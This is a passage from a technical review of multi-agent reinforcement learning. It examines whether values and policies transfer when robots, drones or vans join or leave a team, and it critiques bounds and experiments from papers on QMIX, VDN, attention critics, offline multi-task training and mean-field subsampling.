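The Lipschitz version of the result also covers rewards that are nonlinear in capabilities, as long as the reward changes by at most L times the change in capabilities. L then replaces s_max in the bound. If the reward is the square of the first entry of c̄, L is 2 and the bound rises from 100D to 110D. The bound is looser when the reward depends more steeply on capabilities. For example, if robots must be strong enough to lift a box, and the reward climbs from 0 to 1 as their average strength goes from 0.55 to 0.65, L is 10 and the bound is 190D. If the reward jumps at a single threshold, no finite L exists.

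Mahajan and colleagues finally allow capabilities to interact in any way. Their upper bound then grows like k · 2^k, where k is the number of capability values that can interact. Such a factor can come from a reward with a separate term for every subset of the values, such as lifting times driving for a job that needs both. If each value lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most δ, a product of m values changes by at most mδ. Summing over all 2^k subsets, with coefficients of at most 1, gives a change of up to k · 2^(k−1) · δ, which is 4δ for two values, 80δ for five and 5,120δ for ten.

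Teams with ten interacting abilities aren't necessarily 500 times as sensitive as teams without interactions, because the count adds up the terms as if they all pushed the reward in the same direction. If we also know that the reward stays between 0 and 1 for every combination of abilities, raising one value from 0 to 1 while holding the others fixed changes the reward by at most 1. The reward is a sum of products, so it is linear in each value taken alone. Changing each of k values by at most δ therefore changes the reward by at most kδ, or 10δ for ten values, which removes the exponential factor.

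### What an average leaves out

The linear model has a more basic problem than loose constants. When an agent whose abilities equal the team's average joins, D stays at zero regardless of the agent's influence, so the theorem implies that no value changes. A team of a hundred identical robots would therefore have the same value as a single robot.

If each drone in a team independently spots any given object half the time, one drone sees 50% of the objects, two see 75% and three see 87.5%. If the reward is the share seen, the values at γ = 0.9 are 5, 7.5 and 8.75. The linear bound on each of these changes in value is zero.

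The bound can fail in the same way when an agent is removed. Suppose the two robots that push the heavy cart are identical and one leaves. The average stays the same and the bound is again zero, but the other robot can't move the cart alone, so the optimal value of the bay falls from 9 to 0.

The mismatch in both cases arises because the tasks violate the assumption of linearity, which the version for approximately linear teams can allow for. For the change from one drone to two, η_R has to be at least 0.125, since two teams with the same average earn rewards that differ by 0.25. With η_R = 0.125, the bound is 2.5, which equals the true gap. But the engineer can't know η_R without having already seen what a second drone adds, which is what the engineer wanted to find out.

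The cart example also shows a gap in the proof. The derivation subtracts two Bellman equations for the same joint action, so both teams need the same set of joint actions, but adding a third robot enlarges that set. One can assume that the third robot was always there, with no influence and with actions that made no difference. When a robot is removed, one has to assume that it can still push.

A reused policy doesn't specify what an added agent should do. A third robot with the same abilities as the other two could help push the cart or block its path. The bound on the transfer loss is therefore meaningful only after someone has chosen the new agent's policy.

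Adding an agent can't lower the team's optimal value if the new agent has an action that leaves the world exactly as it would be without it, because the larger team can then always imitate the smaller one. This argument doesn't require capability vectors. Parking outside the room may be such an action, but standing still in a narrow doorway is not.

### Rewards with diminishing returns

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) deals with overlap between agents' contributions, which an average can't express. A submodular reward has diminishing returns, meaning that an agent adds no more to a team than it would to any smaller part of that team. One example is the number of distinct objects that a group of drones has in view.

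Finding the best joint policy is intractable even for a single step, so when the dynamics are known, Chen and colleagues optimise one agent at a time. Each agent gets the policy that adds most to the reward, given the policies of the agents before it. The resulting joint policy is worth at least half as much as the best one, and it can be worth only half. For example, one drone might be able to watch field A or field B, each with ten objects, while a second can watch only field A. If the first drone happens to choose A, the second adds nothing, and the team sees ten objects instead of 20.

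The paper studies learning for a fixed team, but its method also helps with reuse. If a new agent is added at the end of the order, only that agent has to learn, and the enlarged team keeps the guarantee of one half. If the last agent leaves, the remaining agents also keep the guarantee. Losing an agent from the middle of the order is harder to handle, because every agent after it chose a policy to complement it.

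The guarantee assumes that agents move independently of one another and that an extra agent never lowers the reward. It therefore covers drones that duplicate each other's work, but not robots that block each other's way.

### When agents drop out

*Model-Free Learning and Optimal Policy Design in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Fiscko, Kar and Sinopoli, 2023) gives the smaller team its own states and actions instead of assuming a shared joint-action space. A central planner sends a signal to each agent, and each agent's next state depends on that signal and the current states of the other agents. The reward is a sum of one term per agent, so when an agent leaves, its term disappears.

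The dynamics of the remaining agents also require an assumption. *On Confident Policy Evaluation for Factored Markov Decision Processes with Node Dropouts* (2023), a paper on losing a single agent, mentions freezing the departed agent in its last observed state, but averages the agent out instead, as do Fiscko and colleagues.

The others then behave as if the departed agent were still present and spent the same long-run fraction of its time in each state as before. That may suit agents that influence each other only loosely, but it would be wrong for the heavy cart, which would keep moving as though the missing robot were still pushing.

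Under these assumptions, recordings of the full team are enough to evaluate a policy for a smaller team that does not exist yet, so the planner doesn't have to try the new policy on the full team, where it might do badly. The method weights each recorded run by the ratio of its signals' probability under the new policy to their probability under the old one. For the agents to be removed, it keeps the old policy so that the unknown transition probabilities cancel from the ratio.

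These weights can become extreme. If the new policy gives each recorded signal a probability of 0.9 and the old one gave it 0.5, the weight is 1.8 after one step and 357 after ten. The method also needs runs from every joint starting state, and there are 59,049 such states for ten agents with three states each.

Fiscko and colleagues prove that the old best policy need not be best for those who remain. In a simulation, four agents with equally weighted rewards lost two of their number:

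| Policy | Value before the loss | Value after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the full team | 100% | 22% |
| Robust policy | 95% | 37% |
| Best for the remaining two | – | about 42% |

All figures are percentages of the full team's best value. Removing the two agents also removed half of the reward terms, so a large drop was unavoidable, but the old policy earned only about half of what the remaining pair could have earned.

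The robust policy is meant for a planner who knows how likely each agent is to stay but can't switch policies later. The theory behind it has two problems. First, it multiplies each agent's reward by that agent's probability of staying and leaves the dynamics unchanged. In the simulation this probability was 0.5 for all four agents. Halving every reward doesn't change the best policy, yet the robust policy behaved differently from the old one. The paper also describes the robust policy as an average of the best policies for every possible remaining team, which fits the results better. Second, the lemma bounds the robust policy's loss when nobody leaves by a fraction of that same loss. This can hold only if the loss is zero, but it was 5% in the simulation. The simulated gain is therefore better evidence for the robust policy than the theorems are.

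### When agents keep coming and going

In some teams, the members keep changing, as when drones leave to recharge and others take their place. In *Submodular Policy Learning for Distributed Task Allocation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Liu, Ballotta and colleagues (2026) study learning under such turnover, again for rewards with diminishing returns. At each change, the agents that stay keep their policies, and a newcomer starts with a policy that gives every action some probability. During training, the algorithm calculates how much each of an agent's possible actions would have added to the team's reward, given what the others did, and raises the probability of the actions that would have added most.

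The guarantee compares the total reward J that the team collects with half of the best possible total J∗:

½J∗ − J ≤ (K + V_open) / (2η) + ηTNB² / 4 + ½Δ

Here η is the step size of the learning rule, T is the number of steps, N is the largest number of agents present at once, and B is the most that one action can add to the reward. K measures how far the initial policies are from the best allocation of tasks. V_open is the sum of the later increases in that distance, which occur when the tasks change or when agents arrive and leave.

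For a single agent, the distance is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that its policy gives to its best action. A new agent that chooses evenly among five actions therefore adds 1.6 to V_open, if nothing else changes. A pre-trained agent that gives its best action a probability of 0.8 adds only 0.2, but one that was trained for a different task and gives that action a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. In this bound, a pre-trained policy is better than an untrained one if it suits the new task, and worse if it doesn't.

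If turnover is steady, V_open grows in proportion to T, and the average shortfall per step may not shrink, however long the team learns. V_open also depends on the policies the algorithm produces, so nobody can compute it in advance.

The remaining term, Δ, arises because the algorithm maximises the immediate reward. It measures how far the best long-run total exceeds the sum of the best immediate rewards along the path the team took. The theorem doesn't guarantee that Δ is small, and Liu and colleagues describe the result as a decomposition, not a uniform guarantee. They prove a guarantee of about one third of the optimum, apart from the learning terms, for tasks in which the total over the whole run also has diminishing returns, such as mapping an area that doesn't change.

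*Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reaches a compatible result for bandits, problems in which actions earn rewards but don't change the state. Each newcomer adds an error that depends on how uncertain its initial reward estimates are. If all agents are alike, newcomers can start from the team's estimates, which improve over time. If agents differ, newcomers keep adding uncertainty, and some may leave after a single round, before anybody has learned what they value.

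### Does it help a network to know the abilities?

The bounds for capability vectors compare the optimal values of two teams. A trained network may be far from optimal even for the teams it trained with, so only experiments can show whether it generalises to new ones. *Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition* (2021) had already trained agents for teams whose size and abilities both change, and found that a coach helped them handle these changes.

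Mahajan and colleagues checked their bounds in 2022 on a task in which agents forage for fruit. Such a check can reveal a mistake in a proof, but a bound that exceeds the largest possible value will pass whatever the agents do. They then tested QMIX, VDN and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on predator-prey games and on battles in the video game StarCraft. PPO is an actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Agents that knew the team's capabilities generalised better in easy cases but not in hard ones, perhaps because they had not learned to use that information.

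Later results are more favourable. *Generalization of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Policies via Awareness and Communication of Capabilities* (2024) compares robots that are given their capabilities with robots that are given only an identity label, such as "robot 3". In a sensor-network task, both kinds did about equally well in the teams they had trained in, but the robots given their capabilities did consistently better with new team compositions and sizes. This is to be expected, since a label carries no information about a replacement that the network has never seen.

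The same paper trained teams of four robots to collect quotas of material and tested them in teams of eight, ten and 15. Knowing the robots' capabilities helped here too. Communicating those capabilities to teammates gave the best generalisation in the sensor network, but the robots did better without that communication in the quota task.

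## How can a value network take in a different number of agents?

Robots trained in teams of four can work in a team of 15 only if their networks can take input from the larger team, and many networks can't. The first layer of an ordinary network has weights for each number in its input. A critic that takes ten numbers from each of four agents has weights for 40 inputs, so a fifth agent adds ten numbers that have no weights. According to *Transferable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Participating Agents* (Tang, Xu and Wang, 2022), this is why standard actor-critic methods require training a new model whenever an agent joins or leaves.

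An agent's policy network often has the same problem, because the agent's observation lists every teammate's position. The number of outputs can be a problem too, because a network that outputs a value for each joint action needs more of them for a larger team.

Several methods can make the input sizes match, and each assumes something about the new agent. If that assumption is false, the network still outputs a value, but there is no reason to trust it.

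### Padding and masking

The simplest way is to choose a maximum team size, such as ten, and build a network with ten slots. A team of four fills four slots, and the other six are padded with zeros. A mask marks the empty slots so that they don't count in training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *Adaptive Value Decomposition* that padding wastes computation and fails if the team outgrows the maximum.

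Padding can also fail for teams smaller than the maximum size. Suppose agents always fill the slots in order and no training team has more than eight members. The ninth slot then contains only zeros throughout training, so the weights applied to it keep their random starting values. The network would use these untrained weights to process a ninth agent.

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by shuffling the agents and the empty slots at every training update. When they turned off masking and shuffling in a simulated warehouse, performance on unseen tasks fell by about 16%. Shuffling assumes that agents are interchangeable, so a new agent must have the same kinds of observations and actions as the others. If its abilities differ, its observations must reflect the difference.

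### Copies of one network

Many developers avoid slots by giving every agent a copy of the same network, which takes in one agent's observation and outputs a choice for that agent. A new agent gets another copy. The observation must then have a fixed length. *PC3D* (Akman and Kucharski, 2026) ensures this in one task by showing each agent only its three nearest teammates and landmarks.

Copying assumes that the newcomer should do what an existing agent would do in the same situation, which may be wrong even if all the robots are identical. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) illustrates this with the XOR game, in which two players earn a reward only if they choose different actions. If both run the same network on the same input and take the highest-scoring action, they always choose the same action and earn nothing, whereas choosing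 at random would succeed half the time.

Identity labels solve the problem for a fixed team, but not for newcomers, whose labels the network wasn't trained on. HyperMARL, which generates each agent's network from its identity, can't accept a change in team size, so *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Büchi, Flageat and colleagues, 2026) had to leave it out of the tests with new team sizes.

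Patil and colleagues use random numbers instead of labels. At each step, every agent draws a number between 0 and 1, broadcasts it, and then ignores teammates with lower numbers. Agents with the same network and view therefore process different information. The method solved the XOR game every time for the team sizes used in training.

They also trained a policy in a StarCraft-like battle with five units and tested it in one with eight. It won 49.7% of the larger battles without further training, while a version without the random ranking won none. But the ranking lowered the win rate in the training battle from 100% to 83.2%.

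The method failed when a third player joined two that had trained on an XOR game with three actions. The three players never succeeded, although random choices would have succeeded 22% of the time. A likely reason is that two players need only two roles, so nothing in training required a third.

### All teammates on one map

An agent can also observe its teammates as a group. In *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026) study agents that collect objects on a grid. Each agent sees its surroundings as a stack of small maps. An earlier design had one map for each agent, one for obstacles and one for objects, so the stack grew with the team. The new design marks all nearby agents on a single map, so the stack has three maps for any team size. This single map doesn't show which teammate is where, so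 the design assumes that this doesn't matter. Teams of four agents learned about equally well with either design.

A manager can tell each agent which region to work in. Each agent receives a map of its own region and the sum of the other agents' maps. With five possible regions, there are 625 ways to assign four agents and 390,625 ways to assign eight. Takahagi and colleagues calculate that a team of eight would need 6.8 million training episodes for a 99% chance of meeting every assignment. Training each team size from scratch therefore quickly becomes impractical as teams grow.

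Four agents, each with its own network, trained for 30,000 episodes. One agent's network was then copied to every member of a team of a new size, and the result was compared with teams that had trained at that size. The rewards are averaged over the four choices of network to copy.

| Team size | Reward with copied network | Reward after training at this size | Difference | Training episodes at this size |
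|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 116.1 | 103.1 | +12.6% | 10,000 |
| 4 | 131.5 | 141.5 | −7.1% | 30,000 |
| 5 | 140.3 | 145.6 | −3.6% | 50,000 |

The team size is unchanged at four agents, so the 7.1% performance loss comes from replacing four different networks with copies of one. The individually trained agents had divided their region among themselves, while the copies all spread out over the whole region.

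The copied network had three times as much training, so its gain with three agents doesn't show that transfer beats training with that number of agents. Both teams of three collected about 118 objects, and Takahagi and colleagues attribute the copied network's higher reward to fewer collisions. With five agents, the difference in training favors the other network, which makes the copied network's loss of only 3.6% more impressive. For teams of six and eight, Takahagi and colleagues show where the agents collected objects but don't report rewards.

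The copies were also a good starting point for more training. A team of five that started from copies reached a reward of 149.1 after 5,000 episodes, more than a new team reached after 50,000. The reward of the team that started from copies peaked at 161.4 after 20,000 episodes and had fallen to 150.0 by 50,000.

### Attention over the team

Attention combines a variable number of agents into a summary of fixed length. A small shared network first turns each agent's observation into a vector eⱼ. A learned query vector q then gives each agent a score, the dot product q · eⱼ. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights αⱼ that add up to 1, and the summary is the weighted average

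z = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + αₙeₙ

If three agents have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a fourth agent with a score of 2 joins, it gets a weight of 0.40, and the other weights fall to 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. The summary keeps the same length, and the order of the agents doesn't affect it. Training adjusts only the small network and the query, and neither depends on the size of the team.

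Because the summary is an average, it doesn't directly encode the number of agents. If all agents have the same vector, the summary is the same for two agents as for 20. The linear model of capabilities has the same weakness. Agents usually have different observations, which gives the network some indirect information about team size. A developer can also supply the number of agents as an extra input.

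Tang and colleagues built a critic of this kind in 2022. After the attention layer, the critic needs a value for each agent. A separate output network for every agent would leave a newcomer with an untrained one, so all agents share K trained blocks, and each agent has its own mixture of them:

qᵢ = αᵢ¹ q̂₁(zᵢ) + … + αᵢᴷ q̂_K(zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the summary for agent i, and q̂₁ to q̂_K are the shared blocks. The weights come from K numbers specific to agent i, which Tang and colleagues call its selector. The policy network has the same structure. When an agent joins, training adjusts only its 2K selector numbers and a vector that identifies it. If an agent leaves, the others continue without it.

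The main test is a game in which red and green agents must find the home of their own colour. Tang and colleagues trained two agents of each colour for 150,000 episodes, then added one or two more of each. The enlarged teams reached high rewards after about 1,000 episodes, whereas new models took more than 100,000. This comparison excludes the original 150,000 episodes, so it is fair only if the smaller team was needed anyway. When a red agent left, the remaining three immediately earned rewards that a new model took 70,000 episodes to reach.

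After training, new red agents selected the same block as the old red agents, and new green agents selected the other one. The new agents had mainly learned which existing type they belonged to. Tang and colleagues say that a new agent must be similar enough to an existing one, and their game never included a third colour.

### Sums of per-agent values

A team that uses copied networks still needs a joint value during training, because the reward belongs to the whole team. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) introduced VDN, which adds the agents' values:

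Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

A sum can include any number of terms, but it is accurate only if a new agent's contribution doesn't depend on what the others do. Suppose two robots act for a single step and receive a reward of 1 if both push a heavy cart and 0 otherwise. No sum of separate contributions matches the rewards for all four joint actions. The best fit, with all joint actions weighted equally, has each robot contribute 0.375 for pushing and −0.125 for waiting, which gives 0.75 instead of 1 when both push.

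Now eight more robots join, each with a copy of the same network. If all ten push, the sum is 3.75, but the cart still yields only 1. Each robot still chooses to push, so the team acts correctly even though the estimated value is almost four times too high.

The mixing network in *QMIX* (2018) is more flexible than a sum. Its one condition is that Q_tot never falls when an agent's Q rises. This is enough to ensure that if each agent chooses the action with its own highest Q, the resulting joint action has the highest Q_tot. If one agent switches to another action, its Q can't rise, so Q_tot can't rise either. The team can reach any other joint action by such switches, one agent at a time, so no joint action has a higher Q_tot.

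In *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) enforce the condition in QMIX by keeping the mixing network's weights non-negative. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, generate these weights from the full state, so the influence of each agent's Q can change from one state to the next.

QMIX can represent the heavy cart example. If each robot's Q-value is 1 for pushing and 0 for waiting, the mixing network can add the two values, subtract 1 and replace negative results with 0. The output is then 1 if both robots push and 0 otherwise. If a third robot joined and the formula stayed the same, three pushes would give 2 instead of the correct value of 1, so a more flexible mixing function doesn't necessarily transfer better.

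However, QMIX can't represent the joint values for the two robots at the doorway. The first robot should go if the second waits and wait if the second goes, but in QMIX the first robot's action with the higher Q gives at least as high a joint value whatever the second does. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also warns that such a factorisation may not be possible in every problem.

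In both methods, an agent's Q doesn't estimate an expected return on its own, so Rashid and colleagues call it a utility rather than a value. In VDN, adding 5 to all of one agent's Qs and subtracting 5 from all of another's changes neither the sum nor any agent's choice of action. But if the first agent then left, the sum would drop by an arbitrary extra 5. So after the team changes, stored utilities can still be used to choose actions, though their sum no longer estimates the team's expected return.

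### Adaptive value decomposition

The mixing network in QMIX has inputs for a fixed number of agents. Li and colleagues replace it with one that works for any number. An attention layer produces a vector for each agent, which takes the other agents' states into account. A shared network then turns each vector into a weight w and a bias b for that agent, and the joint value is

Q_tot = Σ (|wᵥ| Qᵥ + bᵥ)

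where the sum runs over the agents v that are currently active. The absolute values keep the weights from being negative, so the condition of QMIX holds.

The weights and biases depend on the state but not on the agents' actions, so within any one state Q_tot is a sum of per-agent terms, as in VDN, and can't represent the heavy cart exactly. The method can handle different team sizes, but it lacks part of what distinguishes QMIX from VDN.

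Li and colleagues tested it in a simulation of London's hire bikes, where vans move bikes between stations and the reward is the number of successful rentals. Each van chooses among 165 combinations of a destination and a number of bikes, so four vans have about 741 million joint actions. They trained the method with four vans in each of five regions and then ran it with three, without further training:

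| Method, three vans per region | Rentals | Gain over no vans |
|---|---|---|
| No vans | 7,858 | – |
| Optimisation heuristic | 8,183 | 325 |
| VDN with attention, trained with three vans | 8,233 | 375 |
| Adaptive value decomposition, trained with three vans | 8,354 | 496 |
| Adaptive value decomposition, trained with four vans | 8,372 | 514 |

The transferred networks did as well as those trained with three vans. The difference of 18 rentals is too small to show that they did better, since Li and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. They suggest that training with more vans teaches richer patterns of coordination, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

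Removing one of the four vans is also a mild change. All vans have the same capacity and choose from the same kinds of actions, so the other three may face situations similar to those in training. The zero-shot test didn't include a larger team. It also doesn't show that the new mixing network makes transfer possible, because the vans don't use that network to choose actions. The VDN baseline has the same kind of per-agent network, but Li and colleagues didn't test it on a team size it hadn't trained with.

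Identical vans tend to drive to the same busy stations. The method counters this by starting them in different places and adding random noise to the vectors in their networks. With four vans, rentals fell from 8,445 to 8,333 without these two measures.

### Training on many tasks at once

A network trained on only one team size has no examples of how behaviour should change with team size. Hidaoui and colleagues studied the effects of training on many tasks, using offline methods, which learn from recorded experience without acting in the environment.

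| Environment | Goal | Training tasks | Agents in training | Test tasks | Agents in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Collect food that may need several agents | 5 | 2–5 | 4 | 3–8 |
| Warehouse | Deliver requested shelves | 8 | 2–8 | 12 | 16–32 |
| Battle | Defeat enemy units | 5 | 3–10 | 7 | 4–13 |
| Connector | Draw paths that don't block each other | 10 | 3–13 | 11 | 18–45 |

In total, there are 28 training tasks and 34 test tasks. In the warehouse and Connector tasks, every test team is larger than every training team. The tasks also differ in other ways, such as warehouse size, so the results measure transfer to new tasks in general, not the effect of team size alone.

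For each training task, Hidaoui and colleagues recorded the behaviour of an agent team at regular intervals while it learned, so the data contain both poor and good play. They then trained one network on the data from all the tasks together. The network chooses the agents' actions one after another, taking into account those already chosen, so it is a central controller. It receives no task label and must infer the kind of task from the observations.

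This network was trained in three ways. Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions and learns no values. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) learns action values and lowers them for actions missing from the data. Oryx learns values only for actions in the data. The score on each test task is the return divided by the return of a team trained directly on that task.

Averaged over the three training methods, training on many tasks instead of one raised scores on unseen tasks by a factor of 5.4 in the warehouse, 3.2 in battles, 2.9 in Connector and 1.3 in foraging, for a mean of 3.2. A factor can look large because the starting score was low. The warehouse had the largest factor but still had the lowest final scores for two of the three methods.

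More tasks also mean more data, so Hidaoui and colleagues varied the amount of data separately. In the warehouse, they kept the tasks fixed and increased the recordings up to fivefold. Scores on the training tasks improved, but scores on the unseen test tasks levelled off. When the number of training tasks grew from one to eight, scores on those tasks declined, while scores on the test tasks rose with almost every increase.

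Using only the better recordings helped on the training tasks but made little difference on the test tasks. Mixing the tasks evenly within each update mattered more. Test scores fell by 37% when each update used data from a single task instead.

The decline on the training tasks suggests that the network was too small for so many tasks. In the warehouse, increasing its size from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters steadily improved both training and test scores. In the three easier environments, the improvement stopped at smaller sizes. Earlier work with only one training task had found that the smallest of these networks was the best.

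Hidaoui and colleagues also found that, with two robots in a medium-sized warehouse, the network had learned to send them quickly through the aisles to search. With 32 robots in a warehouse of the same size, where any collision ends the episode, it had learned to move robots that had finished their deliveries into a corner, out of the way.

### A bound for unseen tasks

Hidaoui and colleagues support their results with a bound. Let J_z(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π in task z, and let d be a distance between tasks. They assume that there is a number L such that, for every policy and every pair of tasks,

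|J_z(π) − J_z′(π)| ≤ L d(z, z′)

They also assume that the trained policy π earns at most ε_train less than the best policy in each training task.

Let t be the test task, n the nearest training task and r the distance between them, and let π_t be the best policy for t. The transfer loss can be split into three differences:

J_t(π_t) − J_t(π) = [J_t(π_t) − J_n(π_t)] + [J_n(π_t) − J_n(π)] + [J_n(π) − J_t(π)]

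The outer two each compare one policy in two tasks, so each is at most Lr. For the middle one, π_t can't earn more in task n than the best policy for n, so the difference is at most ε_train. Together,

transfer loss ≤ ε_train + 2Lr

Adding training tasks can reduce r, and a larger network can reduce ε_train, which is how Hidaoui and colleagues explain their two main findings.

The theorem assumes L and doesn't say how large it is. Under one of the distances that they suggest, the Bellman equations provide a value for it:

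d(z, z′) = max over s and a of [ |R_z − R_z′| + γ R_max / (1 − γ) × D_TV ]

R_max is the largest possible reward, and D_TV is half the summed difference between the two tasks' next-state probabilities. Deriving the value-gap bound gives L = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at the discount factor used in the experiments, γ = 0.99.

But this distance isn't useful when the number of agents changes. The theorem requires all tasks to have the same distribution of starting states, or else d must include the difference between the distributions. Padding gives states the same format, but a warehouse with eight robots and one with 32 have no starting state in common. That difference alone makes the bound at least as large as the largest possible gap between two values, so it guarantees nothing.

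A useful bound needs a distance under which teams of different sizes can be close, such as one based on the number of agents. L then expresses the assumption that adding or removing one agent changes the return of any policy only a little. The heavy cart task violates this assumption because one robot can't move the cart alone. Hidaoui and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when tasks differ abruptly in structure.

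They can't compute r directly, so they use a substitute. For the warehouse, they describe each task by its numbers of robots and shelves, scale both to between 0 and 1, and measure the distance to the nearest training task. This distance shrinks as they add training tasks, which they present as consistent with the bound. But adding a task can never increase the distance to the nearest one, so this result doesn't depend on what the networks learned.

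The substitute also doesn't explain one way that extra training tasks can help. On the scaled axis for robots, a test task with 32 robots is at 1 and the largest training team, with eight, is at 0.2. Once the training set includes a task with eight robots, adding more tasks can't reduce that gap of 0.8. They can still help by matching the test task's number of shelves, or by showing the network how good behaviour changes between two, four and eight robots. The bound leaves out this last benefit because it considers only the nearest training task.

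### Did the values transfer, or only the policies?

These experiments score teams by the rewards they earned, so the scores measure how well their policies work. The ten robots at the cart show that agents can choose correctly even when the joint value is far too high. Takahagi et al. and Li et al. transferred networks that output action values, and the agents acted directly on those values. Their results are evidence that the ranking of actions remained useful in the new team, but not that the values were accurate.

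Behaviour cloning provides a check, because it transfers a policy without learning any values. The table gives the test scores of Hidaoui and colleagues after training on all tasks:

| Training method | Warehouse | Foraging | Connector | Battle | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oryx | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| CQL | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

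In each environment, one of Hidaoui and colleagues' two value-based methods comes first, but the lead in foraging and in battles is within the margin of error, and neither method beats behaviour cloning everywhere. These results don't fully support the paper's claim that its approach consistently outperforms behaviour cloning. Values clearly helped in the warehouse, where the recordings varied most in quality and there was more to gain from telling good actions from bad ones. In the other environments, imitation accounts for most of the transfer.

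Akman and Kucharski provide the most direct comparison for central critics. They compared PPO-based methods that differ in the critic used during training. They trained teams of various sizes, up to six or eight agents, and tested them with one or two more agents than the largest training team.

| Critic during training | Covering landmarks | Foraging | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No central critic | −103.4 | 8.24 | 6.17 |
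| Central critic with padding | −86.1 | 7.91 | 2.77 |
| Central critic that accepts any number of agents | −84.4 | 8.40 | 5.67 |
| The same idea with attention, plus PC3D | −79.2 | 8.98 | 7.73 |

In all three tasks, a critic that accepts any number of agents did better than one with padding. But in foraging and the warehouse, it had no clear advantage over training without a central critic. Akman and Kucharski conclude that such a critic improves the training signal but doesn't by itself give agents a policy that works across team sizes.

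PC3D adds a way to pass what the critic has learned to the agents. The critic summarises the team with attention and produces a version of the summary for each agent. Each agent sees only its own observations, so it learns to predict its version from its own history and uses the prediction to choose actions. PC3D had the highest average score in every task, although its warehouse results varied a lot between the five training runs. When the agents were not trained to predict the summary, the warehouse score fell from 7.73 to 6.14, while the foraging score hardly changed.

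Tang and colleagues come closest to testing a reused critic, since their new agents continue learning with critics from the smaller team. But the new agents also receive trained policy blocks, so the speed-up could come from either the critics or the policy blocks. Measuring the critics' contribution would require keeping the trained critics and training the policies from scratch.

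## Can values learned for a small group be used for a very large one?

Hidaoui and colleagues tested teams of up to 45 agents. A power grid may have thousands or even millions of devices to control, too many to train a value function on jointly. If the agents are interchangeable, joint training may not be necessary. Swapping two of them then changes neither the rewards nor the dynamics, so the value depends only on the share of agents in each state, which mean-field methods use as their input.

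### Counting agents instead of listing them

Suppose each agent has four possible states and five actions, which gives 20 state-action combinations. The table shows how many joint action values a tabular method must store if it lists every agent separately, and how many if it only counts the agents in each combination.

| Agents | Listing every agent | Counting agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 million | 42,504 |
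| 10 | 10 trillion | 20 million |
| 50 | about 10⁶⁵ | about 5 × 10¹⁶ |

Counting the agents loses no information if they are interchangeable. The list of shares also has 20 entries for any number of agents, so the input stays the same size. But the table for 50 agents is still far too large to fill in, while a table for five is easy to fill in. The question is whether the values learned for five agents are useful for the other 45.

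### Learning with k agents and acting among n

Anand and Qu (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Global Decision Making*, study a system in which one global agent makes decisions that affect many local agents, as when an operator manages electric vehicle charging. Their method draws on queueing theory, where a dispatcher can compare two randomly chosen queues instead of all of them. Anand, Karmarkar and Qu (2024), in *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to local agents that also choose actions, and call the result SUBSAMPLE-MFQ.

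The reward has one part for the global agent and an average over the n local agents:

r = r_g(s_g, a_g) + (1/n) Σ r_l(sᵢ, s_g, aᵢ)

Here s_g and a_g are the global agent's state and action, and sᵢ and aᵢ are those of local agent i. The global agent's next state depends only on s_g and a_g. Local agent i's next state depends on sᵢ, aᵢ and s_g. Local agents therefore never affect each other directly, so this model cannot represent the heavy cart or the narrow doorway.

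The algorithm trains on only k local agents. It averages the local rewards over these agents and learns their joint Q-function by value iteration, using a simulator to draw m possible next states for each update. In the full system, the global agent draws k local agents at random at every step, looks up the best joint action for that group, and takes its own part of that action. Each local agent does the same with itself and k − 1 randomly drawn others.

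Anand and colleagues state that, with high probability, the resulting policy π satisfies

V∗(s) − V^π(s) ≤ r_max / (1 − γ)² × √(L (n − k + 1) / (2nk)) + 4/√k

where r_max is the largest possible reward and L is a logarithm that grows slowly with k and with the numbers of states and actions. Since (n − k + 1)/n is at most 1, the bound shrinks roughly like 1/√k however large n is. A fourfold increase in k about halves it.

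### How the sampling error builds up

The Bellman equation for k agents differs from the one for n agents only in its average:

Q_k = r_g + (average of r_l over the k sampled agents) + γ × (expected best Q_k at the next step)

Suppose half of all local agents are in a workshop, where each earns 1, but six of the ten sampled agents are there. The sample's average reward is then too high by 0.1. If nobody moves, the error recurs at every step, and the value is too high by 0.1/(1 − γ), or 1 at γ = 0.9. The typical error in the sampled share is 0.16 for a sample of ten and 0.016 for a sample of 1,000. This error produces the factor of 1/√k. The other factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes, as before, from acting on inaccurate values at every step.

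Values learned for a small group can also be wrong for a large one even when the small group is a representative sample. Suppose all local agents start undecided, and each then settles permanently on the left or the right by a coin flip. The global agent can move to either side at each step, and the reward is the share of local agents on its side. With one local agent, the global agent can follow it and get a reward of 1. With very many, about half settle on each side, so the reward is about 1/2 wherever the global agent moves.

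| Local agents in training | Value at the start, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.55 |
| 2 | 6.53 |
| 10 | 5.50 |
| 100 | 4.82 |
| Very many | 4.50 |

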